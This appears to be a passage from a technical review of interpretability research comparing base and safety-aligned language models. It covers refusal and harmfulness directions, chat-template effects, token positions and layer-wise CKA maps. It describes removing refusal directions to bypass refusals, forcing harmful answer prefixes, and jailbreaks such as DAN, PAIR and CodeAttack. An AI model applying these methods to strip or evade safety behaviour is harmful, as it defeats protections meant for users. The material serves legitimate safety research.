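Removing the Llama base direction also had little effect in the base model itself, lowering refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, though adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 59%. A version of Llama that another team had fine-tuned on example replies refused 85% of harmless requests when the same direction was added. So the direction can still have a strong effect after some kinds of alignment training. Du and colleagues suggest that preference training may have made Meta's chat model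 harder to push towards refusal. But the fine-tuned model was not an earlier stage of Meta's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

Du and colleagues' results on truthfulness also fit the format explanation. They computed a truthfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones. For Llama, they describe using the same plain statements for every version, and they read the activations at layer 12 and the last token. On statements about cities, a classifier built from the base model's direction was 95.9% accurate on the chat model's activations, compared with 94.7% for one built from the chat model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction also flipped the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as adding the chat model's own.

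They attribute the contrast to a difference between the two concepts, with truthfulness preserved and refusal altered. But the two models had matching prompt formats in the truthfulness experiments and different ones in the Llama and Gemma refusal experiments, so the contrast may come partly from the method. Computing refusal directions from identical plain dialogues, at the same token in both models, would help separate the two explanations.

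### Adding the template to the same weights

Comparing the same aligned model with and without its template holds training constant. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, ran this test on eight pairs of models with prompts that invited them to talk about themselves. An AI judge marked whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or a claim to experience, such as "I feel".

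| | Base model, plain text | Aligned model, plain text | Aligned model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims to experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

For disclaimers, the change in weights added 24 percentage points and the template another 17. For experience claims, the new weights raised the rate by 9.5 points on plain text, and the template then lowered it by 14. A study that gave each model its usual format would find only the net drop, from 5.5% to 1%, and might conclude that alignment training slightly discourages such claims.

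Maczan also averaged activations at the middle layer of each model, such as layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the straight line from the base model's average to that of the aligned model with its template, the aligned model without its template was 38% of the way. So most of the distance in that direction appeared only with the template. The models had written their own replies, though, so the text differed between conditions as well as the format. The paper doesn't specify which tokens were averaged, and measuring one layer can't show whether the template affects some depths more than others.

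A format mismatch can affect some parts of a model more than others. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* measured how strongly each attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer's attention, pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a wrong answer stated in the prompt. When the phrasing matched but the formats differed, the ten strongest late heads had almost the same average effect in the base model (0.117) as in the aligned model (0.118), while the average for the ten strongest early heads was 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the aligned one. Some of the early gap may come from choosing heads that were strong in the aligned model, but across all early heads, the slope of the aligned model's effects against the base model's was also above one, at 1.33. Because the late heads matched so closely, the template probably did not distort all the measurements, but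 it could still have caused the early difference.

*LLM DNA* (2025) describes a method for recognising related models from their responses, and argues that omitting the chat template gives a fairer comparison. The method's accuracy improved by 1% to 3% when the chat models received plain prompts. Omitting the template makes sense for recognising a family of models, since plain text may bring out what a chat model still shares with its base. That similarity could be a drawback when the aim is to find what alignment changed.

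The direction of a result can also be more stable than its size. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) used identical plain prompts to compare how closely base and aligned Qwen2.5 models followed a reference ranking. The aligned models scored higher at every size, both with plain prompts and with the chat template, but the 3B and 7B aligned models had much larger margins with the template. Such changes in size are a bigger problem for a layer map because it depends on relative sizes. If the template magnifies differences in one layer more than in another, the order of the layers can reverse even though the aligned model remains above the base model in both.

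### Late-layer differences with and without the template

Zhou's *The Convergence Gap* (2026) comes closest to testing this with the tokens held fixed. At each layer, Zhou converted the activation into a next-token distribution and measured its KL divergence from the model's final distribution. A high value in a late layer means the model's prediction is still changing near the output. With each model in its usual format, the aligned model had higher values in late layers than its base model in all six pairs tested.

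To isolate the effect of the template, Zhou fixed one reply per prompt and, for four of the pairs, fed the same reply tokens to three combinations of model and format: the base model without a template, the aligned model without one, and the aligned model with one. Zhou then repeated the test with replies that the base model had written from plain-text prompts. The results below are late-layer differences in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

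| Who wrote the reply | Aligned with template, minus base | Aligned without template, minus base | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, with template | 1.181 | 0.549 | 0.632 |
| Base model, plain text | 0.610 | 0.429 | 0.181 |

On replies by the aligned model, removing the template eliminated just over half of the difference. The remaining 0.549 can't come from the template, because neither model had one. On replies by the base model, the template's share fell to about 30%, and its confidence interval, from −0.105 to 0.467, included zero. The size of the template effect therefore seems to depend on which model wrote the replies. This may be because the aligned model wrote its replies with the template in place, so they suited the templated condition best, but Zhou did not test this.

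Differences in confidence explain part of the gap. When Zhou compared only tokens with similarly confident final predictions, the difference on aligned replies fell to 0.548 with the template and 0.202 without it. The base model's replies no longer showed a clear difference with or without the template, though the matching there was less exact. The comparison doesn't separate harmful from benign prompts, so it can't show whether the template affects refusals differently from ordinary answers.

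Zhou regards plain text as outside the aligned model's normal range, so treats the templated result as the main one. That is reasonable for describing the model as people use it. The plain-text result is just as relevant for finding what training did to the weights, though it may understate the change.

Weng and colleagues profiled refusal across all layers, both with the template and with plain text. With the template, the aligned models' effect was concentrated in late layers. When both models in a pair were given the same plain text and measured at the same position, the depth profile varied across models. Switching to plain text also changed the token at which the researchers measured the aligned models, so the profiles don't isolate the effect of format.

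No published study appears to map the difference between a base and an aligned model across all layers, at the same tokens, with and without the template. Zhou kept the tokens fixed but reports the template comparison only as a summary of late layers, and never ran the base model with the template. Without that run, it is hard to tell how much of the template effect comes from alignment training and how much would occur in any model given the template tokens.

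### The assistant header inside a reply

The template might matter because of its particular tokens or because they come just before a reply. Comparing outputs can't separate these explanations in an ordinary conversation, because the first response tokens always follow the assistant header. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) separated them partly by reinserting the header partway through a reply.

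Researchers forced models to begin with long harmful answers, then inserted the tokens that normally end the user's turn and start the assistant's. Without the inserted tokens, Gemma-2-9B's chat version refused to continue after 500 tokens of a harmful answer in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four sets of harmful requests. With them, it refused in 79.2% to 93.6%, depending on the set. Its weights had not changed, so the earlier failure to refuse did not mean it had lost the ability to refuse.

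Zhang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful replies from a single activation, sampling replies every 25 tokens up to a length of 500. Accuracy at an inserted header token exceeded 99.5% across several model families, and was higher than at the last token of the reply at every layer tested. Accuracy formed a broad plateau across the middle layers, and no single layer stood out. In a small test on one prompt with Gemma 2, internal features linked to refusal in layers 18 to 24 were almost inactive during the harmful text and became active at the inserted header.

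These results largely rule out distance from the beginning of the conversation as the explanation, because the header worked hundreds of tokens into a reply. The classifiers' performance also depends on which token is inserted. In Llama-3.1-8B, even a single header token gave a clearer signal of harm than a newline at the same point. But this control tested only how well a classifier could detect harm from the activations, and Zhang and colleagues do not report whether inserting a newline would also restore refusals.

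The header also starts a new assistant turn. A refusal that follows it is late in the conversation but early in that turn, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the header tokens from the effect of starting a new turn. A comparison method that asked the model whether its previous response was harmful did even better on Gemma, with refusal rates of 95.0% to 99.2%. The question probably helped, but the result suggests that interrupting the harmful answer may be enough in some models. A stricter test would insert the header tokens where no new turn begins, such as inside a quotation, and would start new turns with other markers. Running the same test on base models would also be useful, since Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with their aligned versions and so can't show how much of the header's effect comes from alignment training.

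Measurements by Weng and colleagues suggest that being next to the answer has some effect of its own. When a user turns off reasoning in Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, the template still places an empty reasoning section between the assistant header and the answer. The MLPs' combined push towards refusal, measured on harmful prompts relative to benign ones, was stronger at the last token before the answer than at the header. This held in both models for all four word lists used to define refusal. But the two positions contain different tokens, so token identity and position again changed together.

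## Activations read at different tokens

In Llama 3's chat template, five tokens separate the end of a request from the start of the reply. In several aligned models, activations at the last token of the request group prompts by whether they are harmful, while activations at the last template token group them by whether the model will refuse, even though the model has read the whole request by both positions. Moving the readout position by a few tokens can therefore change which property a layer map shows.

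### Harmful requests that the model answers

An aligned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. If its activations differ between the two groups, the difference could reflect either the harm in the request or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying the model's mistakes: harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. (This is a different team from the one that applied CKA to OLMo2-32B.)

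They tested chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on plain instructions without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around refusals). At each layer, they defined two clusters from the correctly handled prompts and checked which cluster each mishandled prompt was closer to.

| Prompts | Role | Closer cluster if activations reflect harmfulness | Closer cluster if activations reflect refusal |
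|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Define a cluster | – | – |
| Harmless, answered | Define a cluster | – | – |
| Harmful, answered | Test | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless, refused | Test | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

At the last token of the instruction, activations for the models' mistakes (harmful instructions they accepted and harmless ones they refused) tended to group by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template, they tended to group by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also tested the other template tokens after the instruction and the two tokens just before the last instruction token. When results were averaged over the middle layers, only activations at the last instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model. Even one token earlier, the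 pattern failed in at least one model.

They chose these positions because removing the template tokens after the instruction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. This suggests that refusal often forms in the template region, and patching experiments can test that more directly.

They also raise an objection to their interpretation. A model might answer a harmful request because it misclassifies the request as harmless. The request's activation at the template token would then sit among those of harmless prompts even if that token encoded harmfulness. But at the end of the instruction, the request's activation still sits among those of harmful prompts, so the model would have to classify the request correctly there and incorrectly a few tokens later. That is possible, since the later token can draw on further processing, and clustering alone can't rule it out.

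The last instruction token varies between prompts, unlike the last template token, so some of the apparent harmfulness signal at the instruction token could come from surface cues such as the final word.

### The reply-inversion test

For a causal test, the team computed two directions by subtracting average activations, a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. The two were nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one to the activations on harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions had different meanings.

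In the reply-inversion test, the prompt describes a user's request instead of making it, asks whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model therefore gives an agreeable reply when it judges the request harmful and a negative reply when it judges it harmless. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests.

| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | New answer |
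|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

Adding the refusal direction to the cake request shows little, because the model would have answered "No" anyway. The bomb request is more informative, because adding the direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction encoded harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely.

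A commenter on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* questioned whether this "No" counts as a refusal. The model was answering the question, whereas a true refusal would be to decline to answer, which would mean the refusal direction had failed to produce one. The team replied that "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to bring out words with a refusing sense, and that the exact words depend on the context. They expected that without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

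The objection doesn't undermine the main result, since the two directions still had opposite effects on the answer. It does weaken the case for the label, because the direction from the template token may represent negative replies in general rather than a decision to withhold help. A useful check would be to reverse the answer words, so that "No" meant harmful. A direction that simply promotes "No" should still promote it after the reversal.

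The evidence for the harmfulness direction is also uneven across models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering and flipped 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the steering flipped 23% at first. When the test was rerun with steering vectors of matched length and a random direction as a control, the harm direction flipped none and pushed replies towards "safe".

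Zhao and colleagues studied aligned models only, so their results don't show whether alignment training created the separation. They found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal signal of harmfulness. Comparing only this signal before and after fine-tuning would therefore miss most of the change in behaviour.

### Cosines at different tokens

In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends heavily on the tokens where they are read. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token, which agrees with the low value in Llama 2. With both directions read at the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977 after standardising the activations. Within the model's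 written reasoning, it was 0.49.

The cosine of 0.977 is weak evidence about how the model works, because the two directions at that token came from overlapping sets of prompts and were bound to be similar. A low cosine also calls for caution when the two directions come from different tokens, because some of the difference may come from how activations change from token to token, regardless of the concepts involved.

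Other studies reach different conclusions about how separate the concepts are. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds weak cosines between harmfulness directions from instruction tokens and directions from later tokens that distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds harm and refusal almost aligned, with cosines between 0.76 and 0.97 of the attainable maximum, and 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B. The cosines from the two papers are comparable only if the directions come from matching tokens and matching groups of prompts.

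Even the value expected by chance changes with token position. Reblitz-Richardson measured the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which activations vary from prompt to prompt. The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models at the template token where the refusal decision was read, and above 33 at content tokens in the same layers of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. One likely reason is that the template token is the same in every prompt, so all the variation must come through attention.

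Unrelated directions overlap more when they have fewer dimensions to occupy. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, two random directions in the full activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.012. At the template token, the 95th percentile of the cosine between unrelated directions was 0.41. A cosine of 0.3 at that token would therefore be unremarkable, and reading activations at a different token can raise cosines without making any two concepts more alike.

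The refusal direction in OLMo's aligned model was also among the 10% of directions with the least variance. Measures such as CKA depend mostly on high-variance directions, so a layer map could show two models as nearly identical at a template token even if they differed in the direction that controls refusal.

### From the prompt into the reply

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed the harmfulness and refusal directions through the layers and then into the response. For the prompt, they used the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both directions, taking the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from a template token after it. Only the token position differed, so the names of the directions are based entirely on what earlier work had found at those positions.

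In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaked around layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28. Harmfulness and refusal would therefore seem closely linked to a researcher who looked only at layer 12, but nearly independent to one who looked only at layer 27. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak in the middle, and rose sharply at layer 28. Elsewhere in the paper, Chua and colleagues class Qwen among the models whose prompt directions are more entangled, which is hard to reconcile with values that low.

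For the response, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens and changed the contrast as well as the position:

harmfulness direction = harmful replies − benign replies

refusal direction = refusals − harmful replies

The harmful replies came from removing the prompt's refusal direction while the model was writing. Neither contrast matches the one used on the prompt, so a low cosine between a prompt direction and a response direction could come from the new contrast, the new position or both. The average for harmful replies also enters the two formulas with opposite signs, which by itself affects the cosine between the resulting directions.

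The cosine similarity between prompt and response directions differed by model. In Llama, the prompt and response directions stayed aligned at layer 27 for both harmfulness and refusal. In Qwen, the cosines were 0.19 for harmfulness and 0.10 for refusal at layer 12, and about 0.3 for both at layer 27. A harmfulness detector built on Qwen's prompt tokens might therefore work poorly on its response tokens.

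Successful jailbreaks show why the position matters in practice. At layer 27 of Llama, Chua and colleagues compared three kinds:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
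| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

With PAIR, the model seemed to treat the request as harmless and then represent its own reply as harmful. The strength of the response signals should be read with some caution, because the researchers measured each category at the response token where its signal peaked. The readout position therefore differs between categories, and choosing the peak makes a strong signal more likely in each. CodeAttack's signal was still weaker than the others, even though it was also read at its peak.

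Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that harmfulness and refusal signals would appear together. They favoured layers where harmfulness and refusal were well separated at each position but each concept kept a similar direction from prompt to response. This led them to layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen. Du and colleagues had picked layer 11 for refusal in the same Llama chat model, using steering at the last prompt token. These results don't contradict each other, because Du and colleagues were looking for a direction that controls refusal well, while Chua and colleagues were looking for layers where four directions have a particular arrangement.

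### Choosing a layer and a position together

The usual procedure for finding a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It searches over layers and positions at the same time. For each layer l and each template token i after the instruction, it computes

r(i, l) = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

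using 128 prompts of each kind. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates. The researchers then tested each candidate on 32 further prompts of each kind:

1. They removed the direction from the model's activations and measured how strongly the model still favoured refusing harmful requests. They call this the bypass score, and lower is better.
2. They added the direction on harmless requests and discarded the candidate if the model did not come to favour refusal.
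3. They removed the direction on harmless requests and discarded the candidate if the output distribution moved by a KL divergence of 0.1 or more.
4. They discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block particular words such as "I".

They chose the remaining candidate with the lowest bypass score. They measured how much a model "favoured refusing" by the log-odds that its reply would begin with one of a few typical refusal tokens, so they didn't need to generate whole replies. The table gives the chosen candidates for eight of their 13 chat models, with layers counted from zero.

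| Chat model | Selected token | Selected layer | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Last | 17 | 32 |
| Qwen 72B | Last | 62 | 80 |
| Yi 6B | Fifth from last | 20 | 32 |
| Yi 34B | Last | 37 | 60 |
| Gemma 2B | Second from last | 10 | 18 |
| Gemma 7B | Last | 14 | 28 |
| Llama-2 7B | Last | 14 | 32 |
| Llama-3 8B | Fifth from last | 12 | 32 |

The search selected the last token in nine of the 13 models. The template alone doesn't explain which token was selected, since Yi 6B and Yi 34B use the same template, but the search selected the end-of-user-turn marker in one and the final line break in the other. The limit on late layers also affected the results. In Qwen 72B, the search excluded layers 64 and above and selected layer 62.

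A selected layer is the best one only for the token selected with it. Suppose the bypass scores, where lower is better, are −9 at layer 12 and −4 at layer 20 for the end-of-turn marker, and −5 and −8 for the last token. With the same model and prompts, a search over both tokens returns layer 12, while a search over the last token alone returns layer 20. The selected layer is where the researchers extracted the direction. It does not show where refusal takes place, because they computed the bypass score by removing that direction at every layer and every token.

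The choice of token can change even between near-identical models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied a slightly modified version of the search to twelve 16-layer models with the same pretraining data and safety training. The models came from three pretraining runs with different random seeds, and each run had four versions that differed only in the order of the later training examples. In one run, the search chose layer 9 at the seventh token from the end for three versions, and layer 10 at the last token for the fourth. Across all twelve models, the layer stayed between 9 and 11, while the token ranged over the whole template region.

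In five of the twelve models, no candidate passed every filter, and the researchers had to drop the KL limit. They also tried one fixed choice for all models, layer 11 at the second-to-last token. For two models, this removed refusals better than the direction the search had selected for each. In one of them, the rate of non-refusal on plain harmful prompts rose to 0.951 with the fixed choice, compared with 0.799 with the selected direction. The search optimises the first word of the reply on a small set of prompts, so it doesn't always find the direction that works best on complete replies.

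Comparisons between models can be worse when each model is read at its own best position than when all are read at the same one. Chang and colleagues projected prompts onto each model's refusal direction and correlated the results between models. When they used the same layer and token for every model, the correlation was 0.401 higher for models from the same pretraining run than for models that shared only the data. When a search chose the layer and token separately for each model, the difference fell to 0.101. They think this may be because the search chose different tokens for the two models in a pair.

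The same problem affects comparisons between base and aligned models. Du and colleagues found a match at layer 11 between the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but it came from two different token positions, so it may not indicate a stable location.

### The first tokens of unrelated text

Position can matter even when the text has nothing to do with harm or refusal. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow topic, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The models were built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

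They ran each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, both before and after this fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the activation before fine-tuning from the activation after it, and averaged the differences over all samples. They did this only at the middle layer, so the result shows how the difference varies by token but not by layer.

To interpret an average difference in activations, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which words became likely. At the most informative token, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the topic of the fine-tuning, depending on the model. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations also made its answers to unrelated questions resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model with hidden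 training on risky investments began to promote high-growth stocks.

The researchers then gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the model had learned. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the general topic or aim in 91% of cases. An agent that asked 50 questions but had no clues did so in 39%.

When the measurements were repeated at token positions up to 128, later tokens generally carried less information about the training, although the most informative early token varied between models. Clues from later tokens still helped the agent, but less reliably.

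Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. The training examples all share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's component. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the models, as overfitting would suggest. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they became slightly worse, but replacing the component along other directions worsened them by a similar amount.

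Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakened the traces. One ordinary sample for every ten training samples reduced them a good deal, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. However, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data.

Overfitting explains why a constant trace exists but doesn't fully explain why it is clearest at the start. One plausible reason is that early tokens have little context. As a text goes on, its content influences the activations more, and the differences between the models probably vary more between samples.

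The results should not be applied directly to alignment training. Minder and colleagues found minimal or no traces of ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many topics. But when they compared base models with chat models that had later been fine-tuned on a narrow topic, the agent could still identify that topic. If a developer ends alignment training with a narrow stage, a comparison at the first few tokens may mostly show that stage.

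### Large norms at the first token

The first token needs separate treatment because its activation often has a far larger norm, or length, than any other. Each attention head spreads a total weight of one over the tokens available to it, even when no earlier token is useful. Many models learn to put the spare weight on the first token, which is the only one visible from every position. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Early layers write very large values into a few of its coordinates, which makes it easy for later heads to single out. These values stay in the running total of layer outputs until layers near the end of the model cancel them. Attending to the sink changes little because the values that heads copy from it are small.

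These values affect Euclidean distance and cosine similarity in opposite ways. The table shows invented two-coordinate activations in which the first token has a very large first coordinate.

| Token and change | Base model | Aligned model | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, 1% longer | (1000, 3) | (1010, 3) | 10 | 1.0000 |
| First token, small coordinate reversed | (1000, 3) | (1000, −3) | 6 | 0.99998 |
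| Ordinary token, small coordinate reversed | (10, 3) | (10, −3) | 6 | 0.83 |

Distance measures the absolute size of a change, so a trivial rescaling of the first token produces the largest value in the table. If 99 other tokens each moved by 0.1, their distances would total 9.9, and the first token would account for half of the average over the text. The large values appear in an early layer and disappear near the end, so a map of average distance could show a broad rise across the middle layers that comes from one token.

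Cosine similarity has the opposite problem. Reversing the small coordinate is a substantial change, but it barely changes the angle at the first token. A map of cosines read only at that token could make two different models look identical.

Averaging the cosines over tokens can give a different result from averaging the activations first and then computing one cosine. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and alignment training reverses the small coordinate at every token except the first. The average of the per-token cosines is 0.84, close to the value for an ordinary token. Averaging the activations first gives (19.9, 3) for the base model and (19.9, −2.94) for the aligned one, whose cosine is 0.96. Because of the one unchanged token, the measured change (one minus the cosine) is about three quarters smaller with this second method.

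Averaging first also makes the result depend on text length. The sink adds 1000/n to the average of a text with n tokens, so short texts get larger averages than long ones in both models. This shared effect would push a CKA score towards 1. It could partly explain the high scores for OLMo2-32B if its averages included a first token with a large norm.

When the first token is a fixed start marker, its activation is the same for every prompt, so leaving it out of an average removes no information about how the models respond to different inputs. Minder and colleagues instead kept the marker's activation from dominating by analysing each position separately and, when steering, rescaling each difference to the largest strength at which the model still wrote coherent text.

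## Comparisons of harmful and benign inputs

The choice of prompts can change a layer map as much as the choice of tokens. Many studies use both harmful and benign prompts. Maps built from these prompts can be used to answer three separate questions, but papers often combine the questions under one name, such as "safety layers".

| Question about a layer | What the researcher compares | Models needed |
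|---|---|---|
| How much did training change it on harmful prompts? | Activations before and after training, on the same harmful prompts | Two |
| How much did training change it on benign prompts? | Activations before and after training, on the same benign prompts | Two |
| How well does it separate harmful from benign prompts? | Activations on the two kinds of prompt, in the same model | One |

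A layer may change a lot on harmful prompts only because training changed it on every prompt. Another layer may separate harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly even if training never changed it.

### Change on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measured all three in the same pair of models. The pair was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already aligned, and a version of it fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The examples contained nothing harmful, but the fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 13.3% to 25.3%. Their map therefore shows where fine-tuning that weakened safety changed an aligned model, which may not be where the original alignment training changed it.

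They recorded activations at the last token of 300 harmful prompts from HEx-PHI and 300 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They describe putting these prompts in the model's chat template, which suits both versions. For each layer and each set of prompts, let X and Y hold the activations before and after fine-tuning, with one row per prompt, after subtracting the average row from each. Linear CKA is then

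CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. Zhu and colleagues used 1 − CKA as the amount of change and divided one amount by the other:

r(ℓ) = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means the layer changed more on harmful prompts than on benign ones. The ratio was between 1.25 and 1.50 at layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, which the researchers call safety-decision layers. The table shows some of the values, with layers numbered from 0 to 27. The last column gives the difference between the two amounts of change instead of their ratio.

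| Layer | Change on harmful prompts | Change on harmless prompts | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 1.33 | 0.015 |
| 17 | 0.220 | 0.147 | 1.50 | 0.073 |
| 18 | 0.237 | 0.160 | 1.48 | 0.077 |
| 24 | 0.263 | 0.377 | 0.70 | −0.114 |
| 27 | 0.326 | 0.424 | 0.77 | −0.098 |

The last layer changed most on both harmful and harmless prompts, but the ratio of change on harmful prompts to change on harmless prompts peaks at layer 17. Layer 24 has the lowest ratio in the model, although it changed more on harmful prompts than layer 17 did.

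Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its accuracy was about 98% both before and after fine-tuning, so a map of that accuracy would show almost no effect of training. A different classifier predicted whether the model would refuse a given harmful request. Before fine-tuning, it did better at layers 15 to 19 than always guessing the more common outcome. After fine-tuning, it did no better than that guess at any layer.

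A ratio can also exaggerate tiny changes. In the 3B model, the ratio was similar at layers 23 and 6 (2.27 and 2.21), but the change on harmful prompts was 0.181 at layer 23 and only 0.024 at layer 6. Zhu and colleagues dismissed the early layers as noise, which seems reasonable, but it means they did not choose layers by the ratio alone.

CKA subtracts the average row, which removes any shift that all the prompts in a set share. If fine-tuning had moved the activations for every harmful prompt by the same vector, from refusal towards compliance, CKA on harmful prompts would still be 1. Zhu and colleagues measured such shifts separately, along a direction that runs from compliant replies to refusals. The average shift in the 7B model was −7.1 at layers 15 to 19, −15.1 at layers 20 to 23 and −19.3 at layer 24. By this measure, the model moved further from refusal in layers where the ratio is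 mostly below 1. Activation vectors also tend to get longer with depth, however, which may explain part of the increase.

CKA also depends on how varied the prompts are. With one-dimensional activations, it equals the squared correlation between the values before and after training. Suppose fine-tuning adds random changes with a variance of 1 to the activations on every prompt, and the original activations have a variance of 4 on harmful prompts and 9 on harmless ones. CKA is then 4/5 on harmful prompts and 9/10 on harmless ones. The measured change (1 − CKA) is therefore twice as large on harmful prompts, 0.2 against 0.1, although fine-tuning affected both sets equally. A ratio of 1.5 between HEx-PHI and Alpaca could partly reflect such a difference in variety. Computing the ratio between two harmless sets, one narrow and one broad, would show how large this effect is.

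The best evidence that the ratio found useful layers comes from Zhu and colleagues' repeat of the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along the refusal–compliance direction. With the penalty at layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, the rate of harmful replies was 11.3%, slightly below its original level. Extending the penalty to layer 23 raised the rate to 19.3%. In the 3B model, however, penalising the peak at layers 20 to 26 lowered the rate only from 20.3% to 18.7%, while extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 lowered it to 10.0%. Every set of layers they report overlapped with the peak, so the results don't show how well a penalty elsewhere would have worked.

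### The safety-layers method

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure of separation. It identifies a small group of neighbouring layers in the middle of aligned models as crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. The basic analysis has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of normal prompts and a set of malicious ones, and record the activation at the last token in every layer.
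2. At each layer, compute the average cosine similarity between pairs of normal prompts.
3. Do the same for pairs that combine a normal prompt with a malicious one.
4. Plot both averages by layer and look for the layers where the normal–malicious curve falls below the normal–normal curve.

The normal–normal curve is a useful baseline because any two different prompts have somewhat different activations. If malicious prompts differed from normal ones no more than normal prompts differ from each other, the curves would coincide. A gap at a given layer shows that, by that layer, the last token carries some information that distinguishes malicious prompts from normal ones.

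It is harder to draw conclusions from the widening gap. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part common to all prompts, a part of length 5 specific to the prompt and, for malicious prompts only, another part of length 5, all at right angles to one another. The table shows what happens when only the common part shrinks.

| Length of common part | Normal–normal cosine | Normal–malicious cosine | Gap |
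|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

The gap more than doubles, although the part specific to malicious prompts stays the same. A layer that only removes something common to all prompts could therefore be mistaken for the layer where the model starts to detect harm.

A gap between harmful and benign inputs in the aligned model does not alone show that alignment training created it. A base model also has to distinguish text about explosives from text about baking to predict what comes next. The relevant quantity at each layer is the aligned model's gap minus the base model's, measured with the same prompts, format and token position. If the base model's curves for harmful and benign inputs separate at the same depth and by the same amount as the aligned model's, alignment training may have used a distinction that already existed, possibly at other layers.

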